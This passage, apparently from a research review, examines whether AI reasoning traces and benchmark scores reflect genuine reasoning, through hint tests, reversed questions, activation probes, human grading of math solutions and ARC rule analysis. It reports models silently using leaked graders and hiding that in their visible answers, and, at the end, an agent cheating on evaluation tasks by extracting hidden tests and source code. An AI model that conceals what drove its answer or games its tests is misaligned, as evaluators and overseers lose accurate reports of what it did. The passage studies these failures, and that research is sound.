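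Even where the argument applies, it shows only that something the model needs must pass through the tokens, not that the tokens have any particular meaning to a reader. The iGSM model clearly needed its text on the longest problems, but many of its correct answers there came with invalid traces, and lightly shuffled traces helped just as much as valid ones.

The definition of an interpretable step leaves the same gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding whether a token is interpretable either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by reading it, or by considering how training shaped it. Text should be readable if the model learned to imitate human writing, but reinforcement learning adds a separate incentive to make it useful, and they warn that this expectation may not hold if such training increases greatly. Sheffield and colleagues choose a definition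 based on training because developers can apply it before they build a model. Under their definition, tokens are interpretable if they began as ordinary language and the developer has not turned them into another type of data, even if later training makes the text illegible.

Liu and colleagues built an encoding model whose traces preserve the logical structure of a correct solution but are encoded with a codebook. The model was meant to need these traces to answer, so someone without the key would see that it depends on the text but couldn't follow the argument.

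## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Editing a trace can show that an answer doesn't depend on the text, but not where the answer came from. To find the source, researchers plant an answer in the prompt, ask the same question in two opposite ways, or look inside the network before the model writes anything.

### Planting an answer in the prompt

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues. As *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) recounts, they showed in 2023 that features added to a prompt can change a model's answer while its explanation never mentions them. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA and pointed to one option, say (B), in one of six ways:

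- the user remarks that the answer might be (B);
- the conversation already contains a reply from the model that gives (B);
- a black square marks an option in each of ten worked examples, and marks (B) in the real question;
- a block of data attached to the question lists (B) as the answer;
- the prompt includes the code of a grading function that accepts only (B);
- the prompt tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the answer, which is (B).

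The researchers ask each question with and without the hint. If the model answers (B) only with the hint, the hint probably caused the switch. A second language model then reads the trace and judges whether the first model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted option on 50 questions and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those traces, its acknowledgement rate is 30%. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so Chen and colleagues adjust the rate to account for those switches.

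According to *Committed Before Reasoning*, the reasoning models in that study acknowledged the hints they had used only 25–39% of the time. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, cite the same study for a rate below 20%. The two summaries probably average over different models and hints, since the rate varies widely with the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorized access, 77.7% of the leaked graders, 69.9% of the metadata, 53.9% of the user's opinions and only 35.5% of the hints based on an earlier reply, the kind that most resembles ordinary post-hoc rationalization. These figures also depend on the classifier used to evaluate the traces.

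Readers who see only the visible answer also miss many references to hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace with the visible answer that follows it in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The trace referred to the hint in 88% of cases, and the visible answer did in 33%. The study found these references by keyword search, so some may not say that the hint influenced the answer.

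In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about a competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. R1 wrote several times in its trace that the hospital should respect her refusal. It also wrote that the leaked grader accepted only the option of asking a court for a guardian, and it chose that option. In the visible answer, R1 argued at length for a guardian and never mentioned the grader. Several developers now show users only a summary of the trace, so outsiders may not see such an admission even when the model writes one.

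### When the planted answer is right

Many hint tests use only wrong hints. *CRoS* (2026), for example, plants wrong answers in open-ended questions that the model gets right without help. If the model then gives the planted answer, it is unlikely to have reached it by a lucky guess or its own mistake.

Using wrong hints makes it easier to attribute a change in the model's answer to the hint, but a leaked answer raises a benchmark score only if it is right. The relevant rate for a benchmark is therefore how often models acknowledge *correct* hints.

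An August 2026 replication of Chen's experiment tested correct and wrong hints separately in ten Claude models and twenty others. Anthropic had reported in its documentation that several Claude models hardly used such hints any more, which would have made the test uninformative. The replication found that every Claude model still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely followed a user's wrong opinion, but it followed wrong answers in a leaked grader far more often. Every Claude model was also less likely to acknowledge following a correct hint than a wrong one.

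A plausible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning. R1 had to explain why it was setting aside the patient's right to refuse. When the hint is correct, a good argument for it usually exists, and the model can write that argument without mentioning the hint.

The effect on a score could be large. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 problems (70%) by itself and takes the answers to another 40 from a leaked key, which raises its score to 90%. Tests with wrong hints suggest that it acknowledges 70% of the hints it uses. At that rate, a reader who searches the traces would expect to find 28 of the 40 copied answers and correct the score to 76%. If the model acknowledges only 35% of correct hints, the reader finds 14 and corrects the score only to 83%.

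Some of the measured asymmetry comes from how it was measured. The judge counted a hint as acknowledged only if the trace both mentioned it and relied on it, and reliance is hard to establish when the trace also contains a sound derivation. Counting mentions alone reduced the median gap across the thirty models from 34 points to 21. Also, a correct hint can only change the answer to a question the model got wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right when asked again. The replication therefore repeated these questions without the hint and dropped the ones the model got right at least once, about 41%. The median gap was then 19 points.

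The comparison still involves different questions, because correct hints appear only on questions that the model finds hard, while wrong hints appear on nearly all questions. Most of the Claude models had only 14 to 63 usable MMLU questions with correct hints. A fairer test would give correct and wrong hints on the same hard questions.

The asymmetry had the same direction in all twenty models outside the Claude family (ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open reasoning models), so the direction looks general, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The GPT and Gemini models, like the newest Claude models, provide only summaries of their traces, and a summary may leave out a hint that the trace mentions, so the best evidence from outside the Claude family comes from the six open models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely acknowledged them, so a summary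 that mentions no hint is poor evidence that one of these models solved the problem unaided.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints are artificial, and most benchmark prompts don't contain any. Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions to look for answers settled before the reasoning was written. They tested 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the comparison in the first. In one pair, the first question asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second asks whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often arguing correctly from the hemispheres. But it wrongly answered No to the second in 126 of 200, for example by arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

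A model can also contradict itself by accident, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that kind, such as comparisons of latitude, had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points. Finally, the model had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

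| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking budget of 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking budget of 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

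These models are several generations old. The researchers also estimate that 2% of pairs are still ambiguous after filtering. The rates in the lower half of the table are smaller than that, so ambiguity could account for some of the flagged pairs. More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when it had the small budget, but sometimes invented a reason for Yes or No when it had the large one.

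The pattern doesn't prove that the answer came first, because reversing a question could change which facts the model recalls, and honest reasoning from different facts could give the same answer twice. In a median of 52% of each model's flagged pairs, the facts changed and the style of argument did not, so this explanation remains possible. In another 18%, the model kept its facts and changed the argument, which different recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity before it began to reason. On kinds of comparison it wasn't trained on, the probe accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model would answer Yes, so at least part of the model's tendency toward one answer was present before the trace.

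In a flagged pair, the model usually gets one question wrong. It earns a point on the other, even though the same bias may have produced that answer. If a benchmark includes only the question the model gets right, it records a correct answer with a plausible trace. Giving credit only when the model answers both versions correctly largely removes this problem. A model that always answers No scores 50% on the separate questions but 0% on the pairs.

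### Skipped steps in competition mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. They looked for *unfaithful illogical shortcuts*, clearly invalid steps that the model relies on but never acknowledges. A language model screened each important step with eight yes/no questions, and a researcher reviewed every step that met all the criteria.

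One problem is to find all positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2. The trace contains no such examination, although n = 1 is the correct answer.

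| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13 of 69 (18.8%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 5 of 114 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3: 3 of 81 (3.7%) | DeepSeek-R1: 2 of 172 (1.2%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 41 (24.4%) | QwQ 32B: 1 of 115 (0.9%) |

The table gives the share of correct solutions that contained a shortcut. The paper reports 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ 32B, which fits its counts only if each model's shortcut count was divided by the other model's total. In all three pairs, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts. The researchers treat the rates as lower bounds because each model attempted only 215 problems.

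To check whether the shortcuts were simply mistakes, the researchers asked the models in a separate conversation to find illogical steps in their own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported one in all 13 of its flawed solutions, but also in 40 of the other 56, so that result is weak evidence. Its judgements of individual steps are better evidence, because it rejected 17 of the 21 shortcut steps and only 88 of the other 1,240. The model could usually recognize the flaw when asked, although it hadn't mentioned it in the solution.

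Shortcuts also tend to produce wrong answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the 13 problems twice more, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the right answer. Of the 9 solutions without a shortcut, 8 were right. This fits the assumption behind Wen and colleagues' theorem that valid reasoning succeeds more often. The table counts shortcuts only among correct answers, so it understates how often models take them.

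Arcuschin and colleagues write that most responses remain faithful and that traces are still a promising way to monitor models. In their view, a trace is more useful for rejecting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one.

### Reading the answer before the trace begins

Hints and reversed questions reveal an early answer indirectly, through behaviour. Cox and colleagues looked for it in the network itself. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, that were trained to follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism (a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone), whether a conclusion followed from a few premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

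The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, before the model had written anything, the researchers recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers, x. They averaged these lists over the training questions where the model went on to answer yes, and again over those where it answered no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

w = (average for yes) − (average for no).

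For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between the question's activity x and w. If the activity were two numbers instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) for yes and (1, 3) for no, and their difference w would be (2, −2). A new question with activity (4, 2) would then score 0.32, which points towards yes, and one with (2, 4) would score −0.32.

The researchers report the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question whose final answer is yes than to one whose final answer is no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

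| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The models' answers could be predicted almost perfectly in advance on the two tasks where traces made little difference to accuracy. They were much harder to predict on logical deduction, where the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

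Cox and colleagues tested whether the models use this information by replacing x with x + αw at every token as the model wrote. A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. These pushes often reversed answers the model had originally got right. An equally large push in a random direction at right angles to w reversed fewer answers, and the share reversed generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

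The traces changed too. One model at first correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible. After it was pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, inventing a false premise that supports the answer. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. For example, one model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

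These two patterns are the most interesting but not the most common. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a language model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. The last group suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning in general. Steering also continued through the final answer, so it may have affected the answer's wording directly as well as any earlier decision. Stopping it just before the answer would help separate the two effects, but the researchers leave that to future work.

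The results were also much weaker for the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than a random push, even on that task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. The main results come from small instruction-following models answering short two-choice questions, so they may not apply to the models that now top reasoning benchmarks.

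### An early answer and an idle trace

A model may still need its trace to reach an answer that a probe can predict before the trace begins. On the sports task, the probe's AUC was 0.910, yet traces raised accuracy by more than nine points. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUC was 0.956, yet replacing the trace with "..." changed 52% of a sample of correct answers.

An early leaning can also match most final answers but miss the ones that raise a model's score. Suppose it matches the final answer on 90 of 100 yes/no questions, and the trace changed the other 10 from wrong to right. The trace would then have added ten points to the model's accuracy, easily enough to change its place in a ranking.

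Later text can also change a model's early answer. On anachronisms, where the probe was nearly perfect, Cox and colleagues replaced correct traces with misleading ones, and the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers. The researchers call the early answer "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can still abandon it. The experiment does not show whether models do so during ordinary traces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a probe better suited to that question. It labels each sentence of a trace as containing no guess, a provisional guess or the final one, and it uses only the sentences written so far, so it can run while the model is still reasoning.

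Other early signals predict whether the model will answer correctly, which is not evidence that it has settled on a particular answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes on the first few tokens of a trace could predict whether the solution would be correct, even with the difficulty of the problems balanced. The probes may be detecting something like a student's sense that an exam question is manageable, which often comes before the student knows the answer.

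A trace may be a valid derivation even when the early answer never changes. To show that the trace had no effect on the answer, researchers need to find the answer early, then show that it stays the same throughout and that altering the text doesn't change it. To show that the trace is also misleading, they need evidence that something it leaves out, such as a hint or a bias towards answering No, produced the answer.

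### Which benchmarks are most exposed

Yes/no questions are the easiest to answer first and justify later. A guess has an even chance of being right, a slight bias toward one answer affects every question of the same kind, and a short argument for either side is usually easy to write. The reversed comparisons and the probe experiments both used two-choice questions, so their rates shouldn't be applied to other formats without new tests.

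Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness because the right answer is already in the prompt. A model can pick an option first and then produce reasons for it, and leaking a single letter is enough to reveal the answer. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely but don't prevent leaks. Some of the hints in *Unspoken Hints* (2025) give the model an equation to evaluate but not the result. A model that uses one still has to do some arithmetic, so its trace can contain real calculation even though the hardest part came from the prompt.

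Even an open-ended problem can have an answer that is easy to guess. In the Putnam problem about 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, trying small numbers suggests n = 1 well before there is a proof. Problems that ask for a proof of a stated result carry more risk, because the question contains the conclusion. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded problems whose answers are easy to guess or nearly given away, which left 215 of the original 326. On the other 111, a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the model solved the problem, and only the reasoning can show whether it did.

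## Grading the reasoning behind correct answers on real benchmarks

A program can check every line of an iGSM solution, but models solve competition problems in ordinary prose, so a person or another model has to read the solution. Several groups have used a benchmark's existing questions and answer key, and also graded whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was valid.

### Answers and proofs

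Olympiads usually ask for complete proofs, while an automatic benchmark needs a short answer to compare with a key. Some olympiad problems have both, and they show how much an answer key can miss. One example in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, such that for every n

f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n) + g(n+1) = f(n+1) + 1,

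where a raised k means applying the function k times. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It is easy to check that this pair works, because both sides equal n + 2. The hard part is proving that no other pair does.

The model in the example tried two wrong pairs, then tried the right one without deriving it. It checked only n = 1 and declared the solution unique after an argument that miscalculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n. This response gets full marks when graded against an answer key, but it would probably get 0 on the scale the DeepSeek researchers used for whole proofs.

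The effect of grading is easier to isolate when the same solutions are graded by both final answer and reasoning. Comparing a model's scores on an answer-based contest and a proof-based olympiad also captures differences in problem difficulty. In the *Miracle Steps* study, four annotators with advanced mathematical training read solutions from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The study's confusion matrices give the following totals for solutions with correct answers.

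| Benchmark | Correct answers | Unsound solutions | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 316 | 44 | 13.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 40.8% |
| AMC 2023 (another American contest) | 236 | 107 | 45.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 52.5% |

Only one in seven correct answers on MATH500 came with an unsound solution, compared with more than half on OlympiadBench. These shares may not describe the models' ordinary output, because the solutions may not be random attempts. The study puts the model's success rate on such competition problems below 20% per attempt, yet 236 of the 400 OlympiadBench solutions (eight for each of 50 questions), or 59%, reached the correct answer.

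### How a flawed solution reaches the right answer

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people grade solutions by six open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper sorts the flaws into four kinds and gives an example of each.

- **Jump in reasoning.** A problem about pairs of subsets asks for a number based on the ratio of two very large sums. Llama 3.1 70B announced that it would derive a formula, simplify it and calculate the ratio. It did none of this and then gave the right answer, 245.
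- **Logical error.** The quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1, and the problem asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c|. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1. This gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17, which is right. The model checked that this quadratic is allowed but not that every other one gives a smaller total.
- **Calculation error.** The same model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated 3.318 when the true value is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.
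- **Conceptual error.** A problem defines a tower of powers made of 24 copies of 24 and asks for its last digit. The model built a much shorter tower, which also ends in 6.

In the last two cases, the requested answer leaves out the information that would have exposed the mistake. Contest formats can have the same effect. For example, an AIME problem may ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The *Miracle Steps* study describes a solution that gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 but still gives the correct answer, because both sums are 29.

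The same study sorts false positives into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was taking a step without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Testing a few values and claiming a general rule accounted for 21 cases, as did "miracle steps", in which the right expression suddenly appears after a confused derivation.

Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, but the *Miracle Steps* annotators counted them. One solution in *Miracle Steps* proves that applying a transformation twice returns every point to its starting place, so applying it six times changes nothing. The derivation is complete, but the solution was counted as a false positive because the model then made an arithmetic error while checking its result. A false-positive rate can therefore include both solutions with no argument and solutions with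 a stray error, and rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

### How much of the gain from extra attempts is real

Developers can often raise a model's score by generating many solutions to each problem and choosing one. In *best-of-N*, a separate reward model scores N solutions and the highest-scoring one is used. Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N with up to 256 solutions per problem, along with a weighted vote and two kinds of tree search, which build a solution step by step and keep the promising branches.

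Accuracy generally rose with N under both automatic and human grading, so part of the gain came from finding more sound solutions. But human grading always gave a lower score, and the gap persisted as N grew, so extra sampling did not eliminate unsound solutions.

The gap was larger on harder benchmarks and also depended on the type of model. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model had a lower false-positive rate than the much larger, general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. A larger model's correct answers are therefore not necessarily supported by better reasoning.

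Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, dropped the most. Researchers often treat it as the upper limit on what selecting among attempts can achieve. If best-of-N solves 40% of the problems and Pass@N is 70%, a perfect selector could apparently gain another 30 points. Wang and colleagues found a large gap between the two scores under automatic grading and a much smaller one under human grading. On many of the extra problems, at least one attempt had the right answer, but none had a sound solution.

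In a more extreme case, the *Miracle Steps* study gave a version of Qwen3-4B trained on final-answer rewards up to 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME. The model produced at least one solution with a correct answer and sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems. When only the answer had to be correct, its score was 31.2 points higher, or about 58%.

Another version of the model was trained with a reward that scored each whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. Its strict score was 62.6%, and the gap shrank to 21.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores used to train the reward model, and judged the final solutions. The researchers compared its judgements with those of the human annotators and found no bias towards the new model. But the human labels show a more modest change, with unsound reasoning behind 152 of 403 correct answers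 from the first version (37.7%) and 153 of 457 from the second (33.5%). The strict score requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, so its large improvement does not mean that the second model's correct answers were usually far more reliable.

### Four stronger models on 32 selected questions

Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to write long reasoning traces. *Miracle Steps* tested four reasoning models from 2025 on 32 questions. Each model answered each question once, and humans graded every response. The last column of the table gives the valid-and-correct rate over all 32 questions.

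| Model | Correct answers | Unsound among these | Share unsound | Valid-and-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 | 13.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42.3% | 46.9% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% | 40.6% |

GPT-5 and o4-mini differ by 4 correct answers and 12 sound solutions, but the models rank in the same order on both measures.

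These shares apply to a selected set of questions, so they don't estimate how often the models produce false positives in general. A question entered the set only if Qwen3-4B had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts and every one of those correct answers was a false positive. Every question in the set therefore has an answer that a model can reach by bad reasoning. The 13.8% can't be applied to a whole benchmark, which would also include questions that Qwen3-4B solved soundly at least once and questions on which its bad reasoning never gave the right answer. The results do show that stronger models still produce false positives on questions of this kind.

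The counts are also small. With 4 unsound solutions among 29, GPT-5's true rate on similar questions could plausibly be from about 5% to 31%.

The annotators could judge only what a model wrote. They noted that o4-mini tended to give very short or truncated solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its failure rate. In some of its 12 failures, o4-mini may have reasoned soundly without writing the reasoning down. This matters more to someone who wants to know what the model can do than to someone who wants a solution they can check.

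One question from the set asks how many pairs of positive real numbers satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

A short proof uses the fact that x + y is at least 2√(xy), with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 2√(2a) × 4√b × 2√(2ab) = 32ab. Equality requires 2a = 1, b = 1 and 2a = b, so the only pair is a = ½, b = 1. Claude Sonnet 4 found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and claimed it was the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made an error in a substitution. All three count as false positives, but Claude's solution has no argument for the main claim, while GPT-5's omission may be easy to repair. Recording the severity of each flaw would give readers much more information than a yes-or-no grade.

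Formal proofs avoid having to grade prose, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only steps that follow from the rules. But someone must first translate the problem into the formal language, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant challenge that limits wider use. Most mathematics benchmarks still grade by comparing answers.

### The rule behind a correct grid

An unsound solution in mathematics usually breaks a rule that everyone accepts, but a model can reason without error about an abstract puzzle and still miss what the puzzle was meant to test.

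The best-known puzzles of this kind come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. People see the grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as tables of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. ConceptARC is a simpler variant with 480 tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside".

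In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the output grid and a description of the transformation rule in words. They sorted the rules into three classes. In one puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the transformation removes the top and bottom ones. For this puzzle, the three models happened to give one rule of each class.

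- **Correct and intended.** Claude Sonnet 4 removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and kept everything in between.
- **Correct but unintended.** Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stands for the colour, and removed the first two. This fits every demonstration, but the numbers are arbitrary labels.
- **Incorrect.** OpenAI's o3 removed every shape of the smallest size, which doesn't fit all the demonstrations.

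Gemini's rule led to a wrong grid here, but an unintended rule can also give the right one. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude took the least frequent colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be the middle colour.

The table covers the tests in which models received numbers, used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw pictures. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

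| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About a fifth of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini were based on unintended rules, compared with a tenth for Claude and 3% for people. Beger and colleagues emphasize a figure of about 27% for o3 and Gemini, which also includes incorrect rules. For people, unintended and incorrect rules together make up about 7%, or 9% excluding the rules that the researchers couldn't classify.

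o3's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher than people's. If a correct answer counts only when the rule behind it was also intended, o3 succeeds on 55.0% of all tasks and people succeed on between 54.0% and 67.7%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended. The human score is probably higher than o3's, but the missing data prevent an exact comparison.

Classifying the rules took judgement, and in a test with 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's overall rates stayed about the same, but only 54% to 56% of the puzzles got the same class of rule every time. A single odd rule is therefore weak evidence that a model consistently approaches a puzzle that way.

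### Better rules than grids

When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, but the quality of their rules fell much less. The next table compares accuracy with the share of all tasks for which the model wrote an intended rule, whether or not its grid was right.

| Model | Numbers: correct grids | Numbers: intended rules | Pictures: correct grids | Pictures: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
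| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how well the models understood them. All three models recognized the intended transformation more often than they produced the right grid, Gemini about four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's tasks and 77% of Gemini's.

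The researchers conclude that accuracy can overstate competence when models receive numbers and understate it when they receive pictures. Accuracy understated competence on pictures for every model in the table, but it overstated competence on numbers only for o3 and Gemini. With numbers, Claude's rules were about as good as its grids. Nearly 30% of Claude's wrong grids came with an intended rule. Some of these grids failed only because of their format, since accepting other layouts would raise Claude's score from 55.0% to 59.2%.

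### Whether the stated rule produced the grid

The rules in this study are part of the models' answers, not their reasoning traces. A model could find the grid one way and then write a rule that sounds suitable.

To check this, one team member compared each rule with the grid that came with it, and the team discussed unclear cases. When the input was numbers, the rule accurately described the model's own grid in 98.1% of o3's tasks, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The rates were similar with pictures. These figures leave out tasks with a missing or unclear rule or a badly formatted grid.

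This is good evidence that the stated rules are related to the grids, but it doesn't establish that they are faithful. A rule written afterwards to fit the grid would also match it. When the intended rule and an unintended one give the same grid, a match doesn't show which one the model used. The most informative cases are wrong grids that follow from an odd rule. Gemini's grid, for example, contained a mistake that follows from its sorting rule but not from the intended one.

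### An unintended rule is not a wrong one

A few demonstrations never fully determine a rule. If Gemini's rule fits all of them, it has solved the puzzle as given, and marking it down for using numbers seems unfair when it received only numbers. Beger and colleagues accept much of this. They say unintended rules are not incorrect but don't match the human abstractions the benchmark was built to test. They also concede that people might take some of the same shortcuts if given tables of digits, though nobody has checked this.

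An unintended rule therefore differs from a false positive in mathematics, because the answer has a valid basis, but one that may not carry over to other puzzles. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule worked for all the demonstrations and would have worked for the other test grids in the task, but it would fail on a similar puzzle where the bottom shape filled most of its box. That limitation matters to anyone who reads the score as evidence of general abstract reasoning rather than only as a result on this benchmark.

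A small follow-up tested whether the digits themselves matter. GPT-5.2 attempted two versions of the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the usual one and one that was identical except that each digit was replaced by a symbol such as "!" or "?". The scores below come from two separate runs.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

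A solver that worked only with shapes and positions should not lose 14 points when the labels change. The researchers, who call this experiment preliminary, suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. But symbols may also be harder for a language model to read as a grid, which would lower the score even if the model used no numerical shortcuts. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test because it would keep the familiar format.

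### Agents that cheat

On software tasks, a model can also pass by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

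METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the attempts that involved cheating.

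| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer in the other two cases. Any estimate beyond the longest tasks in the test is an extrapolation.

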